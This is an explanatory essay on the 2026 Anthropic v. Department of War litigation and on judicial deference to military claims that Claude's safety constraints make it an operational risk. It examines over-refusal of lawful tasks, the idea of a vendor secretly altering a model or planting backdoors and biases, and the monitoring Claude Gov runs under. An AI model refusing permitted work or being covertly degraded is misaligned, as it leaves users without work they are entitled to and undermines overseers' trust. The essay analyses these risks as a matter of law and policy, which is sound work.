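# Judicial deference to military claims that safety constraints make AI models an operational risk

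## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and how the courts ruled

Anthropic filed two federal lawsuits, both titled *Anthropic PBC v. Department of War*, on March 9, 2026, after the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, shut the AI company out of the military supply chain. The Department's case rested partly on a prediction that restrictions on Anthropic's model, Claude, could make it fail during a military operation. American judges are reluctant to second-guess military officials on such predictions, and the extra weight they give to those officials' judgement is called deference. Two courts considered much the same events and reached opposite results. In August, a trial court in California found that the measures before it were illegal and baseless. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington found that the Department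 had ample support for excluding Claude.

### Claude and its military users

Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns of language from enormous amounts of text and uses them to answer what users type. When connected to other software, it can also carry out tasks without a person directing each step. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that a military system built on Claude could identify an object as a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the weapon.

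Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed history of the relationship in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. Palantir, for example, included it in Maven Smart System, a data platform that the military uses.

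Before the Department relied on Anthropic, one of its agencies spent 18 months vetting the company and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, gave Claude the highest cloud security certification for unclassified information. In July the Department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to introduce AI across the Department. In August a deal with the GSA extended Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

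Restrictions were in place throughout. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Its commercial product also has runtime safeguards, separate software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that could not block anything. Finally, customers agree to a usage policy, a set of contract terms on what they may not do with the model. The dispute was over the usage policy that covered the Department's work, even though the policy did not change how the model behaved and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

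By January 2026 that policy was already looser for the Department's suppliers than for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

### From contract talks to a ban

In the fall of 2025, the Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services.

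Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued about the company's limits on Claude's use in emails with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, from early December until March 4. According to Judge Lin's summary in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic's position was that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance. The company thought Claude could not operate such weapons reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than a user conducting surveillance intended. Amodei further argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing statutes were not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would do little to resolve the concern.

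The Department's answer, as Hegseth put it, was that a supplier able to rule out lawful uses would hold a veto over military operations, and that no private company should have one. Amodei did not dispute that military decisions belong to the Department, and he offered more than once to help it move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one. The remaining disagreement, over whether a company may sell the military a general-purpose model while prohibiting two uses, was narrower than either side's public language suggested.

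Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27, he said, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with other agencies and with the Department's partners. The designation is a statutory label for a threat to information technology, and it lets an agency exclude a supplier. Hegseth warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

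Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that already depended on it, including the Department, had six months to phase it out. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) described the day as a sharp escalation of the fight over military AI.

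Hegseth posted a little over an hour after the President. He accused Anthropic of arrogance and betrayal and directed the Department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also went beyond the designation by declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that made boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customer email.

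The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the GSA suspended it on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them.

After the posts, Michael set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. The main one was that a company the Department no longer trusted might disable or alter Claude during an operation. On March 3 Hegseth signed designations under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law, lets agency heads bar contracts and subcontracts for information technology. Anthropic received notice on March 4.

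The Department's Chief Information Officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Department systems within 180 days. Judge Lin dates that order to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6.

### Two statutes, two courts

Congress left Anthropic little choice but to go to two courts. A company that wants to contest an exclusion under section 4713 must petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the law bars every other court from reviewing the action. That rule did not cover the section 3252 designation, the President's order or Hegseth's post, so Anthropic challenged those in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. The two courts therefore considered different designations, under statutes that each had their own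 definition of supply chain risk, and neither court could overrule the other.

The first ruling came in California, where Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. This temporary order stopped the government from carrying out the President's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation while the case went on. She did not require the Department to use Claude, and she left it free to switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

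The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result at the same early stage. Its April 8 order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), left the section 4713 exclusion in force while the judges considered the case, which they agreed to hear quickly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported at the time that, as a result, Anthropic could not have Department contracts but could keep working with other agencies, and that defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

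On August 27 Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it due process, and had designated it under section 3252 without legal or factual basis. She set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some of the agencies. Judge Lin refused the government's request to suspend the permanent injunction for even seven days, noting that the government had been under the temporary injunction for five months and had shown no harm from it.

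The D.C. Circuit heard argument on May 19. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in early June Anthropic received the Department's decision on reconsidering the exclusion, and that the court joined a second petition to the first later that month. On September 25 the court denied both petitions, two to one. Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713 and rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

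### Where the litigation stands

Both rulings remain in place, and they conflict less in practice than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Department exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Judge Lin accepted that the Department may choose its own AI vendor, but her judgment removes the wider penalties, most importantly the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

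The Department has used that freedom. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior official restated a week after the California judgment that the blacklist stood, although remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested that the administration was divided. Removing the software took longer than planned. Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* relayed an interview in which Michael said the work was over 90 percent complete and promised to finish it by the end of September. The Department stated in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing a BBC report of October 5, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and added that the Department had meanwhile expanded its work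 with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

The government's Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only the March preliminary injunction. Both sides had agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Judge Lin's ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic also warns in the petition that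 any US company could now face punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. The Department declined to comment on pending litigation.

The case was still open in mid-November. Rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit requires a majority vote of the eligible judges. A June order in an unrelated case, *In re: Donald J. Trump* (2026), listed eleven judges. President Trump appointed both judges in the panel majority, Katsas and Rao, but Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has counted almost twice as many Democratic as Republican appointees on the full court.

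In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on the same site on November 20, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and none of them requires the judges to vote for rehearing in this one.

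## The argument that safety constraints could make a military AI system fail

Emil Michael traced his alarm about Claude to the American raid in Venezuela in early January 2026. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the raid, which the company has called a routine question. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said on a podcast in March that the question made him wonder what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next operation and left American forces at risk. His worry does not depend on what Anthropic meant by the question.

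1. Claude carries constraints that Anthropic chose and the Department did not.
2. Those constraints can stop Claude from doing a task that the law allows and a commander needs.
3. The people using Claude cannot reliably foresee when that will happen.
4. In combat, a task left undone, done late or done wrongly can cost lives.
5. Relying on Claude is therefore a security risk, whether or not anyone at Anthropic wishes the military harm.
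6. No measure milder than excluding Claude removes the risk.
7. Courts should accept military officials' word on these points, which involve predictions that judges are badly placed to make.

Anthropic does not dispute that it builds its own choices into the model. It has disabled help with making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a set of principles it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit majority quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, who said these principles include "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority added that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

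A model refuses when it declines a requested task, and over-refuses when the task was legitimate. "Overly constrained" is a convenient label for a model that over-refuses often enough to matter. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael instead wrote of "unreasonably restrictive terms", referring to the contract rather than the model's training.

Over-refusals are hard to foresee when the constraint is a general principle. A user can easily learn that Claude will not help make a nerve agent, but it is much harder to predict how respect for privacy will affect a particular request. The outcome depends on everything else in the request, so two requests that look alike to an analyst may get different answers. Testers can try thousands of prompts before deployment and still miss the combination of details that comes up during a raid.

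All software fails sometimes, so occasional refusals are not enough to show that a model is a security risk. But unlike crashes, which are about as likely during a payroll run as during a firefight, over-refusals would probably be more common when a request involves killing, deception or spying. Those requests distinguish military work from ordinary business. Even a low average refusal rate could be a risk, because a unit that has built its planning around Claude may have no quick substitute.

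If all this is true, milder measures look weak. Testing cannot cover every situation, and a ban limited to weapons would leave Claude in contractors' products that supply information to those weapons. The call for judicial restraint can also appeal to courts. In April, the D.C. Circuit panel weighed one company's possible financial loss against "judicial management" of how the Department obtains AI during an active conflict, and left the exclusion in force.

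Even this version has two gaps. It treats constraints only as a cause of failure, but Anthropic kept its two prohibitions partly because it expected Claude to fail at the prohibited tasks. In a January email that Judge Lin quoted, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A drone that must wait for a human order may miss its chance to fire, but firing on the wrong truck is also a failure. Whether a constraint makes failure more or less common overall is a question of fact.

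The argument also depends on whether Claude is riskier than its replacements, and by how much. When the Department excluded Claude, it turned to other companies' models, which also refuse some requests.

### Which constraints can stop a task

Anthropic's training, monitoring software and contract terms differ greatly in their power to interrupt a military task.

A constraint trained into a model can interrupt a military operation without anyone sending a signal. Training changes the numbers inside the model that determine its answers, so a disposition to refuse stays with the model wherever it runs, including on a classified network that Anthropic cannot reach. The disposition can differ between customers, though. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the commercial models, which may refuse to work with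 such material.

A runtime safeguard can also stop a task if it is designed to block. Because it is separate software, it can keep an answer from the user even if the model has produced a good one. Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

A usage policy works through people, such as a contractor's lawyer who advises against a use, or a vendor that complains of a breach and declines to renew the contract. The policy itself cannot block a request. If a soldier ignored it and typed a prohibited request, Claude would answer or refuse according to its training.

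The contract dispute therefore had less to do with the technical danger than it appeared to in public. Both prohibitions that Anthropic refused to drop were in its usage policy. If the company had accepted the "any lawful use" term, the model and its training would have stayed the same. To address over-refusals, the Department would have needed a further commitment, such as a promise to retrain Claude wherever it declined lawful work, unless both sides took the term to require that already.

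### Four fears in one example

Suppose an intelligence analyst has 5,000 intercepted messages from an armed group abroad and asks Claude which ones point to an ambush on a supply convoy that leaves at dawn. The interception is lawful, and the usage policy permits analyzing foreign intelligence. Department officials have conflated four different ways this could go wrong.

Claude might refuse if the request resembles prying into private correspondence, or helping to kill people, closely enough to trigger a trained-in constraint. Partial compliance would be worse, because the analyst may never notice that a summary is missing some names and places. After an open refusal, the analyst at least knows to try another tool. Either failure could happen without anyone at Anthropic doing anything or knowing about the convoy.

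Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it partway through an operation. For example, an executive who objects to it might cut the service after Claude has sorted 3,000 of the messages. Someone at the company could do this only if they knew what the unit was doing, decided to interfere, and had a technical route into the military network.

Anthropic might secretly train a future model to overlook evidence that would lead to an air strike. Once the Department installed it, the model would give wrong answers that looked normal. The company would not need access during the operation, but it would have to intend the harm, conceal the change and get it past the Department's tests. A company could also cause a problem unintentionally, by making its models more cautious for the general public and having some of that caution carry over into the military version. In that case, an analyst would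 get an ordinary refusal.

Even if Claude works perfectly, the people around it might hesitate. If some of the messages went to phones in Ohio, a lawyer might ask whether sorting them counts as "mass surveillance of Americans", which the usage policy forbids, and the convoy could leave before anyone has an answer. Even a sympathetic reader could find Anthropic's terms unclear. A Lawfare columnist who supported the company's lawsuit, and called the government's action a gross abuse, still advised the company to refine its red lines.

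The "any lawful use" term helps most with this kind of hesitation. The lawyer would still have to decide whether the law allowed the search, but the Department could settle the question without asking its supplier. The term would help much less if the model refused, and it would not stop a vendor determined to cheat. Evidence for one of these fears is also weak evidence for the others. Even a log full of refusals would not be evidence that Anthropic can access a military network, and Claude might still refuse to read the messages if Anthropic were proven to have no such access.

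### What the Department put in writing

Hegseth's January 9 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, included his order on the "any lawful use" term under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order dealt with the issue as a question of contract language, and Lawfare traced the build-up of the dispute with Anthropic to it. Press reports that winter quoted Hegseth saying the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". By then he was describing how a model behaves, although the clause he had ordered governs only what a customer may do with the model.

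Judge Lin found that Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2 was the sole analysis behind the section 3252 designation. The Department also relied on it for the section 4713 designation. Michael first argued that Anthropic sought "an operational veto" by insisting on contract restrictions that went beyond the law, and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

He also wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation if it felt that the Department had crossed its red lines. Claude might also "drift", meaning its performance could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Because the technology is opaque, a change by the vendor might introduce weaknesses that are hard to detect. The Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with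 "hidden biases or backdoors".

To argue that Anthropic was hostile, Michael gave a history of the negotiations in which the risk grew at each stage. In his account, the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operational decisions, used the talks for publicity, and became increasingly hostile in the press. Finally, during active military operations, its leadership questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract plainly permitted. Michael concluded that a manageable business negotiation had become "an unacceptable national security threat".

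Of these complaints, the one about an approval role best supports the prediction of operational failure. Michael later explained in a declaration to the California court that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, a contract term could delay an operation by requiring such a call, without any change to the software.

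Anyone who accepts the rest of the history has evidence of motive, and so a reason to think deliberate interference more likely, but it is not evidence of how often a trained-in constraint would make Claude refuse an analyst's request. Judge Lin understood the memorandum's primary risk to be that Anthropic would make its software stop working, and treated a hidden change in a new model as secondary. In her account of the memorandum, she does not mention ordinary refusals, which happen without anyone at the company acting.

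Michael came closer to expressing that fear on CNBC, in remarks reported in The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He objected to the "different policy preference" in Claude's constitution and said it could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection". In a longer quotation in BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*, he added that this concern was "really where the supply chain risk designation came from". His mention of body armor suggests he was worried about more than refusals, and thought contractors who use Claude to design equipment would get worse designs. He gave no example of this in either report.

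The government changed its emphasis in court. In a March filing in California, which Dawn covered, it objected to Anthropic's "continued access" to the Department's warfighting infrastructure. Michael wrote in a March 17 declaration that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk in model updates. In the final California briefing, the government's lawyers wrote that the Department feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

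Anthropic had by then told the D.C. Circuit that all large language models are opaque, and that a real saboteur would have signed the Department's contract and kept quiet. The second argument is a good response to the fear of a poisoned model, but it doesn't address over-refusal, which can happen without a saboteur.

The D.C. Circuit majority largely avoided the question of intent when it summarized the Department's case. It cited the restrictions that Anthropic encodes in Claude, the occasions when they had stopped government work, and a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. The judges wrote that this dispute left the Department uncertain "whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". That wording combines a commander's doubt about what the contract allows with doubt about how the software will behave, but a usage policy can create only the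 first.

### Risk without sabotage

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, openly argued that a vendor can pose an operational risk without intending harm. It filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at AFPI, summarized the argument the day after Judge Lin's August judgment. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that the military can face an operational risk when a supplier is able to hold back, change or set terms for technology that troops depend on, "even without an intent to sabotage".

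He agreed with Judge Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, and he conceded that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that the company cannot reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This position is easier to defend than Michael's because it does not require believing that Anthropic is an enemy. Commanders plan around what they can count on, and they cannot count on a supplier that may refuse, even in good faith.

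Thayer also argued that the terms of war belong to those most accountable to the American people. That view has support well outside his political camp. An essay in Tech Policy Press endorsed Anthropic's positions and called the designation "a brazen abuse of power", yet argued that the people and their elected representatives should set such limits, because a company that attaches policy conditions to defense contracts is making public policy. This argument would hold even if Claude never refused a request. It is a reason for the Department to buy from someone else, which Anthropic accepts it may do, but it is not evidence that a system built on Claude would fail.

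AFPI's argument that safety constraints could make a military AI system fail depends on what the vendor can actually do. If the vendor could withhold or alter Claude during an operation, that would clearly be an operational risk. If it can only attach conditions to Claude's use, those conditions stop a task only when someone in the chain of command holds back because of them. Similarly, an army would not want a truck manufacturer to decide which roads its trucks may take, but the trucks would keep running whatever the sales contract said about roads.

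## What it means for a court to defer to military judgement

Thayer also complained that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that a vendor like Anthropic creates. He was asking for more deference. A court defers when it accepts a conclusion from an official that it would not accept from anyone else on the same evidence. For example, a judge defers to a general who says a model is unreliable if the judge accepts that conclusion on thin evidence because a general reached it, but not if extensive test results persuade the judge.

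Judges differ in how much extra weight they give an official's military judgement. Some treat the official much like a respected expert witness, while others decline to look at the substance at all. A judge may also defer heavily on one question in a case and not at all on another. These questions can include what happened, what will probably happen, what a statute means and what the court should order.

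### Where deference enters a case

When someone challenges a federal agency's decision, judges do not normally hold a trial to settle questions about past events, such as whether Claude refused a government user's request last year. They look at the administrative record, which is the set of documents the agency had before it. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California wrote in her August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the court asks whether the evidence in that record permitted the agency to decide as it did. An agency can therefore win even if the judge would have read the evidence differently. This kind of deference is not special to the military, since a wildlife agency gets it too.

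Predictions are harder to review, because no document can prove them. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a naval facility in Washington State that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the civil service board hearing his appeal could not review the substance of the denial. A clearance decision is a prediction of whether someone might give away secrets, and the majority thought outsiders without the relevant expertise could not sensibly second-guess it.

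*Egan* applies much better to the question of whether Anthropic's executives would sabotage a model than to the rest of the Department's case, because that question is about loyalty, as it was with Thomas Egan. (The Department's own vetting agency had answered a similar question in Anthropic's favor when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.) Whether Claude will refuse to sort intercepted messages is a question about software, and an engineer can test it by making the request 10,000 times, which the Navy could not do with Egan.

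The justices also left room for Congress to provide for closer review, and in the 2018 law Congress let excluded suppliers petition the D.C. Circuit. That makes it hard to argue that judges must stay out altogether, though it does not settle how closely they should review an exclusion.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American advocates wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the State Department lists as a terrorist organization, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute made that training a crime, even though it consisted of speech. The government predicted that even peaceful help would free up the group's resources for violence and make it look legitimate. The Court accepted this prediction, six to three, without demanding hard proof. It did have an affidavit in which a State Department official explained how such groups exploit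 outside help. It also had findings on the danger that Congress had written into the law, whereas Congress has made no findings about Claude.

Chief Justice Roberts also warned in that opinion that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and he refused to defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment. Judge Lin quoted both points against the Department. She had asked its lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

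Courts defer much less to the executive on the meaning of statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still consider the agency's view and must respect any discretion that the statute gives an official. The Court left deference on facts and policy in place.

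Judges, not generals, therefore decide whether an ordinary refusal counts as a "supply chain risk". A court that rules for the government on this point may not be deferring to the military. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the D.C. Circuit for resting key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. If he is right, the judges misread the law through their own interpretation, not through deference.

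The discretion a statute gives an agency is hard to separate from the statute's meaning. Section 4713 requires the head of an agency to determine that an exclusion "is necessary to protect national security". According to a summary of the September opinion, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. *Loper Bright* permits that reasoning, provided the judges have first decided for themselves which risks the statute covers.

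Finally, a court can defer on the remedy. Judges asked to block a government action consider the harm to each side as well as the law, and they usually take military officials' account of the harm very seriously, as the Supreme Court did in a 2008 case about Navy sonar. This deference can decide whether the action stays in effect for months before any court rules on whether the officials were right.

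### What deferential review still requires

The usual authority on the minimum explanation courts require from an agency is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts. When it became clear that nearly all new cars would get belts that passengers could detach, the regulators doubted that the rule would save many lives and repealed it. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because the regulators had not considered requiring airbags alone and had not properly explained why people would leave the belts detached.

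Under *State Farm*, an agency acts unlawfully if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence or is too implausible to pass for expertise. The justices accepted that regulators must often act without knowing how things will turn out, but said they must explain why "substantial uncertainty" justifies their decision rather than merely cite it.

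An official who says that nobody can be sure how Claude will behave is telling the truth, but *State Farm* also requires the official to explain why that uncertainty justifies excluding this supplier. Judge Lin applied this test to the section 3252 designation and found the Department's reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence.

Courts applying *State Farm* presume that an agency's stated reason is its real one. If there are signs that it is not, they can examine whether it is a pretext, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that Anthropic's litigation shows why judges must distinguish genuine security judgements from pretextual ones.

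### Military knowledge and software engineering

The usual reasons for deferring to the military are its expertise, its need for secrecy and speed, its accountability to voters, and the grave harm a mistake could cause. Not all of these reasons support deferring to its claim that an AI model might refuse an order.

Expertise is the most important of them, and the claim draws on several kinds.

| Part of the claim | Knowledge needed |
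|---|---|
| Which tasks units will give Claude, and how urgently they need answers | Military operations |
| How often Claude refuses those tasks | Software testing with realistic military requests |
| How often a replacement model refuses them | The same tests on the replacement |
| Whether Anthropic can change or stop a model in use | Software and network engineering |
| Whether Anthropic's leaders would want to | Counterintelligence |
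| How quickly a unit notices a refusal and switches to another tool | Military exercises |
| What a delay of that length costs | Military operations |
| How much of this risk to accept | Policy |

A judge has good reason to defer to the military on how a ten-minute delay affects a convoy. That reason doesn't extend to how often a model refuses requests, because even an experienced officer knows no more about that than a judge does until someone tests the model.

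The Department can still answer the question, because it has engineers of its own. According to evidence that the government did not dispute in the Northern District of California, the Department and outside cloud companies test every new Claude model with prompts that imitate real uses before the Department approves it. If the testers had reported that Claude refused too many lawful requests, a court would have had a strong reason to trust their reading of the results. But the Department asked for deference to its expertise without showing that it had used it. The administrative record contained no discussion of the testing and no explanation of why it would fail to reveal hidden biases or a decline in performance.

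The government's lawyers argued that predicting supply chain risk fell within the Department's "area of special expertise", so review had to be "most deferential". The wording resembles that of *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), in which the Supreme Court deferred to nuclear regulators who assumed that buried waste would not leak. Those regulators were the government's specialists in the relevant science and had studied it at length. Judge Lin answered that even with "maximum deference" she could find no articulable basis for suspecting covert sabotage. In her view, the Department's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked.

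At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the D.C. Circuit majority expressed doubts about Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But Judge Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

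Judge Rao's description is accurate, but in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. Opacity can justify keeping all such models away from a weapon, but to exclude only one, the Department needed a reason specific to Anthropic. Judge Lin found that its only remaining reason was that it did not trust the company.

### Secrecy, speed, accountability and the cost of error

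The Department might well be unable to publish a log of a model's refusals during a raid, because it would reveal what the raiders were trying to do. But courts can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy is a weak reason for offering none. In California the government filed the whole administrative record on the public docket, and it offered no evidence that a need for secrecy had kept it from giving Anthropic notice.

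Commanders cannot wait for a hearing during an operation, but dropping a supplier is a slower decision. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it was willing to accept whatever risk of refusal there was for up to that long, in wartime. The delay suggests that judges had time to ask for reasons, though it does not show that the fear of refusal was false, because a sudden removal might have been more dangerous than a gradual one. Judge Lin also pointed out that the Department controls when any new Claude model goes into use, so a worry about future versions was not an emergency.

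Accountability, which Thayer also invoked, is a better argument for the Department, because it is a good reason to let elected leaders and their appointees decide how much risk is tolerable. But elections do not make an official's estimate of a refusal rate more accurate, and voters cannot correct an estimate they never see. Congress is also accountable to voters, and it chose to limit when the Secretary may exclude a supplier.

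The Department's most intuitive argument is that soldiers may die if a court wrongly keeps Claude in use, whereas a company loses money if the court wrongly lets the Department remove it. Even a small chance of the worse outcome therefore seems to justify removal. This assumes that removing Claude would reduce the danger, but the model that replaced it might refuse too. If Claude refused one urgent request in 10,000 and its replacement refused one in 5,000, excluding Claude would double the number of refusals, and the higher the stakes, the worse that decision would be. The danger to soldiers is a reason to find out the two rates, since the stakes alone don't show which is higher.

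The Department can reply that it didn't know either rate, and that a cautious commander avoids a tool whose maker has openly objected to some of its uses. A supplier's public objections are a poor measure of how its software behaves, but they are a warning sign, and it is not irrational for a commander to act on them. A court might reasonably accept this caution for a few months while someone ran the tests. It seems a weaker reason for a permanent exclusion if nobody runs them.

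### When the executive really knows better

Robert Chesney, a law professor then at the University of Texas, proposed a test for deference in "National Security Fact Deference", a 2009 article in the *Virginia Law Review*. A court should ask whether the executive is more likely than a judge to be right about the particular fact in dispute, given the executive's information and expertise. Chesney did not think that the words "national security" should settle the question. He thought judges should also consider constitutional roles and practical concerns such as secrecy, but examine each in context.

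On this approach, the case for deferring to the Department is mixed. The Department probably knows better than any judge how units use Claude and what happens when an answer comes late. It could also know better how often Claude refuses, if it has checked. An intelligence service might have information that no court could gather itself about whether Anthropic would turn to sabotage.

The Department's regulations require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence before a designation under section 3252. The Northern District of California found that the assessment came instead from Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael said in a declaration that his office had taken over these assessments for AI after several reorganizations because of its AI expertise. Judge Lin held that relying on his assessment broke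 the regulations, since nobody had amended them.

On Chesney's approach, the substitution matters for more than procedure. It is sensible to ask a research and engineering office how often a model refuses lawful requests, and such an office may well be better at answering than an intelligence office. But Michael's memorandum of March 2 dealt mostly with whether Anthropic was hostile and what it might do, which is what intelligence officers assess. He was also judging the motives of people he was bargaining with, and he dated his assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. A judge could accept that the Department has great expertise in both engineering and intelligence and still doubt that it used much of either.

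### How the two courts weighed the harm

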